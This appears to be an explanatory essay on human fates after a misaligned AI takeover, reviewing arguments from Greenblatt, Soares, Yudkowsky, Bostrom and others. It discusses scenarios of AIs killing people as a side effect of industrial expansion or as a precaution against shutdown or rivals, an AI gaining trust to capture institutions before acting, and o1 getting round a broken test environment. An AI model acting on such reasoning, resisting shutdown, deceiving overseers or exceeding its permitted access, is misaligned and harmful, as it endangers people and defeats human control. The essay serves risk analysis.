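# What would happen to people after a misaligned AI takeover: extinction, disempowerment or preservation

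## Takeover, extinction, disempowerment and preservation defined

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, rather than people, come to hold effectively all power on Earth. Most of the literature asks how likely a takeover is and how to prevent one. Views on what would happen to people afterwards range from the death of everyone, through survival in some small protected part of the world, to fates that some writers judge worse than death. Much of the disagreement is about how AI systems would behave, but some is about definitions, because two writers can picture the same future and disagree on whether to call it extinction.

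### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ enough from what its developers intended that it acts against them. The usual account of how this could happen starts with how the AI is trained. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, developers reward the system for some outcomes and penalise it for others, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that human values are too complex to write into a reward by hand, and that nobody is close to inferring them in full from how people behave, so any near-term attempt would give the system a flawed copy. A capable system might well notice the mismatch, but Ord worries that researchers do not know how to build one that would then correct its goals instead of working around the people who object to them.

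Ryan Greenblatt defined takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Under his definition, a takeover happens when AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power. This excludes cases where a dictator conquers the world with obedient AI, where a society sells its power to AIs in deals the AIs largely honour, or where human minds running as software hold an appreciable share of the power.

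The definition also excludes a slower loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people losing influence through many small changes, none of them a seizure of power, until they passively consume a culture that machines make. The end state might look much like the aftermath of a takeover, but a takeover begins with AI systems acting to get power.

### Goals, intelligence and resources

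Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a mind far more intelligent than ours would not necessarily be kinder, though many people expect it to be. A superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

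The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones a real training process would produce. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated goals. One objection is that if there are objective moral facts, as moral realists believe, perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp them and act on them. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines this as one of four challenges to the theory. Bostrom answers that an agent could reason impeccably about means and still lack whatever other faculty moral understanding requires. If the thesis is right, we can't infer from an AI's great intelligence that it would treat people kindly after a takeover. We can't infer that it would be indifferent to them either, since an AI with some concern for people is as possible as one with none. Bostrom does think that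 a goal like calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than concern for human welfare.

An agent's conduct can be partly predictable even when its final goal is unknown, because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal, so it has a reason to resist being switched off or having its goal changed. Matter and energy are useful for nearly everything, and an AI that can build self-copying spacecraft could gather them across a large part of the universe after one successful launch. Even an AI that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made them correctly, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so. In a footnote, Bostrom applies this to people: "Human beings might constitute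 potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

This argument is also limited, because it covers many goals and situations but not all. Bostrom grants that other powerful agents complicate it in ways nobody fully understands. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between goals of broad and narrow scope. A trading system that wants as much money as possible, forever and by any means, has a broad goal. A system that wants to give sound advice on one trade within the next minute has a narrow goal and little use for vast resources. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have very broad goals, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

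### Three outcomes

Extinction means the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, the biological definition used in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. The paper also notes that people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone else.

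Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) treats extinction as one form of permanent disempowerment, while Bales sets extinction aside to examine the loss of power itself. He starts by distinguishing two kinds of power. One party has *power over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. A party has *power to* insofar as it can take a broad range of actions, and Bales is most concerned with the power to build a flourishing life.

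He then names three ways in which people could be worse off:

- Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players without dominating them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the power to get food and shelter, form relationships and make a decent life.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation.

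Domination always has a victim, but one side can gain "power to", the ability to get things done, without the other side losing any. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and leaves her patients able to do more as well. Instrumental convergence predicts only that AIs will seek "power to", because the ability to get things done helps with any goal. An argument that AIs will disempower humans because they will seek power therefore needs another step to show that humans would lose power as a result.

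Bales describes two ways AIs might disempower people. They might take control of people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This argument works only within what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where AIs are strong enough to subdue humanity but weak enough to need its work or fear its resistance. It is also strongest if force serves the AIs better than trade. Alternatively, AIs might use up the land, energy and materials that people need. This requires no interest in people, only goals broad enough to make the AIs insatiable. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants its main proponents' assumptions, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative.

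Preservation means that humans, or something derived from them, continue to exist because the AIs allow it. It usually comes with disempowerment. It is also compatible with biological extinction, if the AIs keep only a set of recordings. People can also survive without being preserved. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps Earth while AIs hold the rest of the Milky Way, because human weapons would make Earth not worth seizing. Survival there depends on a deterrent, and AIs that face such a deterrent may not have effectively all power, so a takeover may not have fully happened. If the AIs instead left Earth alone out of mild concern for its inhabitants, humans would hold the same territory, but only with the AIs' permission. Bales counts humanity as largely disenfranchised in both versions, though he leaves somewhat open whether "disempowerment" fits a people that can still build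 a flourishing civilisation.

### Existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Potential here means the range of futures still open to humanity, and Ord includes cases where a little of it remains. The group Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by defining the catastrophe as the destruction of the "vast majority" of that potential. Besides extinction, Ord lists two other existential catastrophes, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a form with little or no value.

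An existential catastrophe therefore does not require anyone to die. If misaligned AIs took control for good and everyone lived, humanity would be in the position that chimpanzees are in now, with its future depending on what another kind of mind wants. Ord's definition would normally count this as an existential catastrophe, because humans could no longer choose among possible futures. But he writes only that a takeover "could easily" be one, and that with luck the result might be good or decent. Sienicki and Sienicki are also cautious, because calling a loss of agency existential is partly a value judgement about which forms of influence matter. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost value. These could give different results after a takeover. If the AIs filled the galaxy with something worthwhile,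 the loss might be smaller when measured by value than when measured by what humans could still have chosen.

### Hard cases

Suppose AIs keep several billion people in a large, comfortable reserve, where everyone is healthy and nobody has to work, but the inhabitants have no say in anything outside it. No one has died or been incapacitated, yet humanity is completely disenfranchised. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once said that with luck the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that we should not want this even from kind owners, because a power that could interfere with people at will dominates them even if it never does so. Ord's definition probably covers the reserve too, since he holds that fixing civilisation in its present state for ever would be an existential catastrophe if its potential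 greatly exceeds that state.

Suppose an AI scans people's brains, runs the scans as computer programs, called uploads, and does away with the bodies. Humanity is then extinct in the biological sense. Greenblatt counts being uploaded as death only if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection. A person might object simply because of what happens to them after the scan. A world of willing uploads therefore contains no humans by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, but Greenblatt would not call it extinction. Consent does not settle whether an upload is the same person who was scanned.

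The two definitions disagree in the opposite direction if an AI rewires everyone's brains so that they warmly approve of its rule. The species survives biologically, but Greenblatt, who uses almost exactly this example, counts it as death. On his definition, a person has died if someone modifies them without informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as dying, or that turns them into an extremely different person. Humanity could therefore be extinct with eight billion people still biologically alive. Many readers will find that a strange use of the word, but it fits what most people would fear, which is that no one they know would still be there. Bales, who asks about influence rather than survival, treats the shaping of human preferences as closely related to disenfranchisement. The approving population might still cast every vote, but always for what the AI wants.

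Timing also complicates the definition of extinction. The survivors of a takeover might have too few children, and the last of them might die two centuries later. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that concluding it will go extinct requires assumptions about biology and technology. Greenblatt requires that extinction come within 300 years of the takeover and that the takeover cause it. This case meets the first condition, and it meets the second if, say, the AIs left the survivors too little land to raise families. It does not meet the second if the survivors made an informed decision to let humanity end when they could have continued.

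*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much can hang on the cut-off. It describes survival after a takeover by a hazard *m*(*t*), the rate at which extinction threatens at time *t*, so that the probability of humanity's surviving until *t* is

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

An estimate of the chance of extinction means little without a time limit. If the hazard were a constant 0.5 per cent a year, an invented figure, extinction would be certain eventually and the expected survival time would be 200 years. The chance of extinction within 300 years would be 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 per cent, so more than a fifth of these futures would not count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition. The gap between the chance of eventual extinction and the chance within 300 years can be far wider if the hazard falls over time. If the probability of survival eventually shrinks like 1/*t*, extinction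 is still certain, but the expected survival time is infinite.

The last case is the least settled. In it, AIs let the present generation live out their lives but breed their descendants, over many generations, into docile creatures that look roughly human. Biologists could disagree about when humans had gone extinct. Greenblatt does not discuss this case directly. He does not count human-like beings that an AI creates afresh, with no real descent from people now living, as a continuation of humanity, but he accepts that people may change themselves into something very inhuman if they choose to with full information. The bred population would descend from people now living but would not have chosen the change. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's remark that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, so on Ord's view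 a new species need not be a loss. This one would be a loss because its makers shaped it for their purposes and closed off everything else it might have become.

For the broad argument, we need only define extinction as no living humans and note where a writer uses Greenblatt's stricter terms. His estimates of how many people would die use his own definitions, so they count as dead some people whose hearts would still be beating.

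The first question about what follows a takeover is what AIs would do if they did not care about people at all and nobody else gave them a reason to spare people. Any argument for survival has to explain why the outcome would differ from this default. The AIs might have some small concern for people, humans might have something to offer them, or other parties might give them an inducement. If one of these reasons is enough, the next questions are in what form people would survive and whether they would want to. Only after answering these questions can we judge how much the prospect of survival should change the effort people put into preventing a takeover.

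## Death as a side effect: the argument from indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that people would die even if the AI had no feelings about them, because it would put whatever keeps them alive to some other use. This is the usual reply to the idea that an indifferent AI would leave people alone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He quotes MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

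The argument has four premises:

1. The AIs hold effectively all power, so people cannot stop them.
2. At least some of the AIs want more matter and energy, and they never reach a point where they have enough.
3. The industry that gathers all this destroys the conditions people need to live.
4. The AIs have no reason to hold back. They do not care about people, and nobody else rewards them for sparing people.

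If all four premises are true, everyone dies, even though no AI set out to kill anyone. The first premise is what "takeover" means. Greenblatt accepts the inference in his notes for Redwood Research, though he thinks that many or all people might well survive a takeover. In his view, AIs with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The disagreements are therefore about whether the premises would hold, above all the second and the fourth.

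### The energy of the biosphere and the Sun

Living things store energy, which people use by burning wood and eating plants and animals, and an AI could use it too. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the sum, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning the whole biosphere would give an AI about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and it could do this only once. Soares thinks even a small head start has value, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and launching slightly earlier would let the AI reach a few more of them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying in the comments, considers this gain negligible compared with the time an AI could save by letting its industry wreck the climate. On Soares's own figure, that seems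 right. Still, an AI that cares nothing for living things will harvest them whenever they yield more energy than collecting them takes, even if it is also harvesting the Sun.

The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and the essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that this mass would be useful for almost any goal. The energy a machine contains limits how much computing it can do, and most of that energy is in its mass, so an AI that wants more computation would want more matter. The essay predicts that a far superhuman AI would convert at least half of the Sun's mass into machines, fuel and supporting equipment. A more familiar proposal is to leave the Sun burning and surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches its light. Soares expects Earth to freeze once the shell is in place. Yudkowsky describes the shell as turning sunlight into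 infrared, which would still carry heat but which plants could not use to grow.

Some people reply that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky answers them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc 6.4 million metres in radius at a distance of 150 billion metres, so it catches a fraction of the Sun's light equal to

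(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An AI that built a shell around the Sun to collect its energy would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that energy by leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, was $77 when Yudkowsky wrote, since Arnault had about $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare the sunlight merely because it had plenty, just as Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he is rich.

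Many readers took this as a remark about Arnault's character, so Yudkowsky clarified that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth explains very little about whether he will want it. Nor would it help if he gave money away at random, because he could pay for fewer than three billion things, and there are far more than that to choose from. An AI that did care about people would not need a large solar system to look after them. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

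The comparison is sound but limited. The solar system is so large that an AI would give up only a small share of its resources by sparing Earth. That matters only if the AI has some interest in sparing it. Whether an AI would have even a small interest is a separate question, and if it did, the small size of the sacrifice would matter a great deal.

### Waste heat

In the central story of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an AI called Sable takes over and no longer needs human workers. According to Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, Sable then either kills people directly or expands its manufacturing until they die as a side effect, for instance because its waste heat has boiled the oceans. We can check the waste-heat scenario with simple physics.

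Machines turn almost all the energy they use into heat, whether they are smelting metal or running software. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how this heat would affect a planet whose energy use keeps growing. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the whole surface of Earth, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases add.

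Sunlight supplies far more. It arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages to 340 over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, or about 121,000 terawatts in total. That is roughly 6,000 times the heat that humanity releases now.

Suppose AI-run industry on Earth doubles its energy use every year. Since 2 to the power 12.6 is about 6,000, the heat it releases would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs after 12.6 years. The effect on temperature follows from the fact that a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. In Balbi and Lingam's model,

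ΔT / T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1,

where T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), ΔT is the warming, Q is the heat from industry per square metre and F is the absorbed sunlight per square metre. When Q equals F, the temperature rises by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19. The average surface temperature would then be about 69 °C.

People would be in danger well before that. Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from earlier research, and the table shows when yearly doubling would reach each one.

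| Years of doubling | Heat released (terawatts) | Eventual warming | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 0.01 °C | Negligible |
| about 9 | 10,000 | 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide, if the warming is fast |
| about 10 | 21,000 | 12 °C | Large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| about 12 | 88,000 | 42 °C | Earth begins to lose its liquid water |
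| 12.6 | 121,000 | 54 °C | Industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight |

The table shows the temperatures at which the planet would settle. The surface would take time to reach them because the oceans warm slowly. But Balbi and Lingam think the model probably understates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as extra water vapour.

I made up the figure of yearly doubling, and nobody knows how fast AI-run industry would grow. At 2 per cent a year, the typical rate since the Industrial Revolution, it would reach the same point after about 440 years. The number of doublings needed hardly depends on the details. If engineers found a way to release only a tenth as much heat, industry could double only 3.3 more times before reaching that point.

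The source of the energy matters more. The table is for energy from a source like nuclear fusion, which releases heat that would otherwise stay stored in matter. Solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. Even covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C in this model, but people would starve because there would be no farmland left.

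The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 44 doublings from present human energy use. If energy use doubled every year, a shell being built around the Sun would still catch less than 1 per cent of its light after 37 years. Heat from industry on Earth would have killed everyone more than two decades earlier. Faster growth would shorten both periods but not change their order. The order would reverse only if the AI moved its industry into space early, and it might have little reason to hurry, since many machines can work in heat that would kill a person.

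This fits Christiano's view that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more important and more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere. He also thinks an AI could avoid this damage with a fairly short delay, more like a month than a year, which is why sparing people would take up such a small share of what the AI stands to gain, but an indifferent AI would not accept even that delay.

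### AIs that stop at enough

The argument so far assumes that the AIs keep growing. An easygoing AI, or one whose goal has what Bales calls a narrow scope, might take what it needed and stop long before the planet warmed by a degree. Yudkowsky and Soares give several answers to this objection.

Their simplest answer is that AI companies would replace an AI that wanted little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, Yudkowsky writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Customers pay for systems that keep working on hard problems, so training rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which was tested in 2024 on a computer-security challenge. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network,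 found an unsecured system that controlled the test programs, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the hidden text.

This example shows persistence, but only on one task. Once o1 had the text, it had no further use for the network. An AI can work extremely hard at a goal that takes little energy to achieve, so the example is better evidence that training produces tenacious AIs than that those AIs will want the Sun's energy.

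The next answer is that a modest AI might not stay modest. Someone who hates work might build a servant that never stops working, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a lazy superintelligence could do the same (*Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan good enough to reach some threshold, while a maximiser looks for the best plan. If a satisficer builds a maximiser that shares its goal, the result will almost certainly reach the threshold, so building one is a plan the satisficer would accept.

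However, many other plans pass the same test, including plans that use little energy and build nothing. The argument shows only that a satisficer has no objection to building a maximiser, not that it will build one. Over a long enough period this difference may shrink, because the satisficer would need to build a maximiser only once, and the decision might be impossible to undo.

Developers could try to train an AI that was lazy and also refused to build anything less lazy than itself. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this restraint would be superficial. They think "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way to plan than "push a little, but not too much, and build nothing that pushes harder", so the AI would lose its restraint as it grew more capable and modified itself. They base this prediction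 on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, but nobody has yet built the systems it concerns.

Yudkowsky's last answer is about AIs with many goals at once. Suppose training leaves an AI with a hundred different desires and that its overall preference is the sum of them:

U = B + N,

where B covers all the desires that the AI can fully satisfy and N is a single desire that more energy always serves a little better. Once B is as high as it can go, the AI still gains by collecting more energy. One insatiable desire out of a hundred is therefore enough to make the whole AI insatiable. The conclusion does depend on nothing in the sum counting against growth. An AI that mildly disliked changing its surroundings would stop expanding when the next gain from N was smaller than that dislike, and one that mildly cared about people might do the same.

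Greenblatt considers AIs that might not care about fast industrial growth or might dislike change for its own sake. He thinks they improve people's chances only a little, for two reasons. If several AIs share power and some want to grow quickly, growth will happen unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. People might also die from whatever else the AIs did. The first reason has less force if one AI, or a group that acts as one, is in charge. *On Eating the Sun* allows that such a group might be wary of steps it could not reverse, but expects it to use up the Sun anyway, since it could later turn the machines into something else. That reasoning does not apply to killing people, which the group could not undo.

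There is also reason to expect an AI that takes over to want a lot of resources, since one that needed few would not usually seize power. The exceptions are AIs that seize power for a limited purpose, such as preventing anyone from switching them off. Such an AI might have no use for a larger industry afterwards.

Jakub Kraus disputes an earlier step in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced creatures who also want ice cream and space travel. They argue that training will likewise give AIs strange desires that no developer chose. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can pause training, test the system and change it. He therefore doubts that a superintelligence would want to disempower humanity. His argument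 is a reason to think a takeover is less likely, but it is less reassuring about what would happen after one, because by then the developers' tests and corrections would already have failed.

### What indifference has to mean

When commenters objected that an AI might care about people a little, Soares replied that his post was only about an utterly indifferent AI, and that the case for everyone dying needs a further argument that AIs will not care about us at all. He makes that argument elsewhere. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* states separately that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

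The first point can hold even for an AI whose goals involve people, since it may have no use for the people who already exist. The book imagines a chatbot called Mink, which its makers train to keep users talking. If Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, it has no reason to keep the human ones alive. The second point is much harder to establish. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most ways of caring a little would still not give people a good future, which is not the same as arguing that everyone would die.

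Comparisons with animals give the argument only limited support. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) includes the book's example of orangutans, whose forests people clear for the land, although most people would rather the orangutans thrived. This illustrates harm without malice, but some orangutans are still alive, partly because people are not wholly indifferent to them. Soares makes a similar point about horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived and which survive because some people enjoy having them around.

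The argument also requires that the AI have no practical reason strong enough to make it spare people. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that an AI with no affection for humans might still keep them alive for trade or science, or because it worried about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

Christiano thinks that killing by pure indifference is possible but less likely than three other routes to human extinction. One is a war between AIs, in which a side that paused to protect people might lose, so people could die as a side effect even if every AI involved would slightly prefer them to live. Another is a fairly weak AI that kills people to take over. The third is an AI whose preferences conflict with human survival, for example because it wants to turn Earth specifically into a giant data centre.

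Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, recommended the book to general readers but disputed this part of it. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he writes that it is not clear that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. He expects fewer deaths from a wildly superintelligent AI than from one barely able to take over, because the weaker AI might have to kill people to take what they have, even if it would rather not.

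## Killing as a precaution or a weapon

An AI that bears people no ill will might still kill them on purpose. The weak AI that Shlegeris describes would kill people to take what they have. Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes and Christiano's comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* give other motives. Killing many people might help an AI win power, or keep it by removing anyone who could build a rival. It might also save an AI a few days in a race against other AIs. Some AIs would also try to seize power and fail, and could kill many people in the attempt.

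A slight concern for people is a weaker protection here than it is against industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks it could be enough to make an AI shield people from its factories, but probably not enough to stop it killing people if that helped it take over. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an AI values people's survival at a share *g* of everything it could win, and killing them would raise its chance of winning by Δp. It gains by killing them if

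Δp > g.

An AI with so little goodwill that it would spend only a billionth of its resources on people would therefore kill them to improve its odds by two in a billion. A percentage point would be worth ten million times the share of resources it would give up to spare them. The calculation assumes that the AI would weigh killing against other things rather than simply refuse to kill.

Δp shrinks as the AI grows stronger. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. At that point killing people gains the AI almost nothing, and even a very slight preference for their survival would outweigh that gain. An AI whose values stay the same might therefore have a strong reason to kill people in the year it takes over and a negligible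 one ten years later.

### Killing to win

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argues that mass death would help an AI that is only a little more capable than humanity as a whole. People could attack such an AI, sabotage it or build a competitor, so their deaths would leave fewer ways for the rest of its plan to fail. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats.

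Killing people also has disadvantages for an AI, and they are greatest when it is weak. An AI that still depends on human workers to run power stations and repair machines would cut off its own supplies by killing them. Greenblatt points out that sparing people may help an AI keep human allies for a time. Mass death would also alert people who had not yet noticed that an AI was seeking power, and some of them could still switch it off.

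An AI has most to gain from killing people after its machines can do without them and before it is safe from them. That period could be long or short, or might never occur. An AI would have a strong motive to kill if its robots could run an economy while governments could still fight back, but little to gain if it had already captured the governments by the time the robots were ready.

AI 2027, a forecast in story form published in 2025, follows the second path. Its leading AI, Agent-5, could plausibly launch an open coup in late 2027 but judges this too risky, because people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it becomes indispensable to officials and mostly follows the rules. By 2029 people know that the AIs could overpower them, but most trust the AIs, which have thoroughly captured political institutions. A successor kills nearly everyone in 2030, when people have become an obstacle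 to its factories.

Greenblatt uses this story against the claim that takeover requires mass killing. In it, killing people at the end made almost no difference to the AI's chance of taking over. Killing large numbers earlier would have made the outcome less certain and provoked a stronger response, while the AI could gain power by waiting. The story is an illustration, so it doesn't show how likely an AI is to be this patient. It does show a coherent plan in which an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to kill them until it has taken over. People would still be in danger after that if the AI wanted the land.

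The commenter who thinks killing would help objects that a takeover that leaves most people alive seems plausible only if one AI becomes so strong so quickly that it need not fear anyone, and Greenblatt considers such sudden leaps unlikely. Greenblatt answers that an AI can also reach that position slowly, as Agent-5 does. For that to happen, people would have to keep trusting the AI for years and miss or ignore the signs that they shouldn't.

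### What killing 90 per cent would gain over killing 30

Even if some killing helps an AI take over, more killing may not help much more. Greenblatt asks about the "marginal returns to death" and whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve an AI's odds more than killing 30 per cent would.

How many people an AI would have reason to kill depends on what threatens it. If the threat is organised resistance, killing 30 per cent of the population might already leave governments and armies unable to act together, and killing another 60 per cent would then add little. If the threat is that someone will build a competing AI, the survival of advanced industry matters more than the number of people alive. A smaller catastrophe could halt that industry for years, while killing 90 per cent would still leave about 800 million people, whose descendants might eventually rebuild it. To remove the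 threat permanently, the AI would have to kill everyone or keep watch over the survivors.

One of Greenblatt's critics concludes that killing approximately everyone is the better strategy in most cases, since it removes humanity as an intelligent adversary. Greenblatt, by contrast, guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction, leaving aside futures in which industrial growth causes extinction. Extinction accounts for 5 of those 25 percentage points and the rest come from futures in which some people survive the takeover, so he evidently expects many AIs to kill far fewer people than they could, or to kill no one.

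### The analogy with coups

Greenblatt also draws on the history of coups, which often involve little bloodshed. He thinks avoiding it is often the plotters' best strategy and that the same would hold for an AI. The record partly supports him. In *Will there be blood?*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin (2019) found that people died in just under half of the 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 that she studied. Even deadly attempts typically kill a far smaller share of the population than the AI catastrophes in this debate would.

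Critics in the comments on the Redwood Research notes reply that coup leaders want people to rule over, so every death reduces what they win, whereas an AI needs no subjects. Greenblatt answers that rulers of countries that get most of their wealth from minerals need very few of their citizens. A critic responds that these rulers still have to sell the minerals, and foreign governments may impose sanctions on a regime that commits mass murder. An AI that plans to take over the whole world would not need to keep foreign buyers.

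The critics are right that an AI would lack this restraint, but even an AI that doesn't need people would need a reason to kill them. Greenblatt concedes a more serious objection, that indiscriminate killing might help an AI even though it does little to help human plotters. A coup usually succeeds when the army and officials accept the new ruler, and killing distant villagers does nothing to bring that about. An AI that feared all of humanity, however, might benefit from killing people indiscriminately.

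De Bruin's other findings suggest when a takeover would be violent. Coups against military rulers are less violent than coups against civilian dictators, which she attributes partly to the rulers' choices. Military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed, and they tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to cling to it. People facing an AI takeover would be more like the civilian dictators. They would find the AI's strength hard to judge and would have good reason to fear the result, so many would fight if they saw it coming. De Bruin also finds that coups by senior officers are less violent than coups by junior officers and enlisted men. If that is because senior officers start from a stronger position, it fits the view that weaker AIs would kill more, but other differences between the two groups might explain it.

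The British conquest of Australia is a grimmer comparison. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a set of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, describes how settlers seized land and devastated the Aboriginal population. The settlers wanted the land and did not need most of the people living on it, which is closer to the position of an AI that wants Earth's resources. The comparison is weaker evidence about killing as a deliberate precaution, because much of the harm came from the settlers' expansion, as it would from an AI's expansion in the argument from indifference.

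### Preventing a rival superintelligence

Even after taking over, an AI could have reason to kill people as a precaution. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if people alone were not. He thinks killing people would be much easier than building a monitoring system that could detect and stop every attempt to build one while clever people tried to get round it.

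An AI could have this motive without wanting ever more resources. Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in a Noema interview, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. He argued that an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would prefer a world without people, because they might switch it off. When the interviewer proposed a limit of 100 paperclips a day for ten days, Bostrom replied that the AI would try to maximise its chance of making exactly that number, and would still have a reason to remove anyone who might interfere. So an AI that was content with very little energy, and might never boil the oceans, could still kill people to protect what it had.

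Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, disputed Soares's comparison in the comments. He argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human with far less than a trillionth of its resources, and that the energy needed would not be large compared with what human bodies use. The police could be copies of the systems that already guarded the rest of the AI's society, and could also help run the place where people lived.

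Shulman's figures hold up for an AI that has spread into space. If the police used 800 gigawatts, the power that human bodies run on, they would take about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, which is 500 times less than a trillionth. But 800 gigawatts is also about 4 per cent of the energy humanity uses today, which might matter to an AI that had only just taken over.

An AI would also need time to build robot guards. In AI 2027, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output then doubled every year, making one robot for each person would take about nine years. The AI could watch people with far fewer robots, but it would have the fewest guards in the early years, when a rival could do the most harm.

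Shulman's reply does not show that a wholly indifferent AI would spare people, since such an AI would kill them to save even a tiny amount of resources. But if an AI has some reason to keep people alive, the threat of a rival need not outweigh that reason, because policing takes few resources.

Other commenters doubt that people would pose this threat for long. One argues that a superintelligence would be far better than humanity at building the next superintelligence, so it should worry more about whether its own successors share its goals. A rival would also start from behind. If the AI's industry doubled every year, a rival that started at the same size five years later would be 1/32 as large. Someone correctly replied that an AI can have both problems at once. Even so, the danger from people would be greatest during the transition and would fade quickly afterwards.

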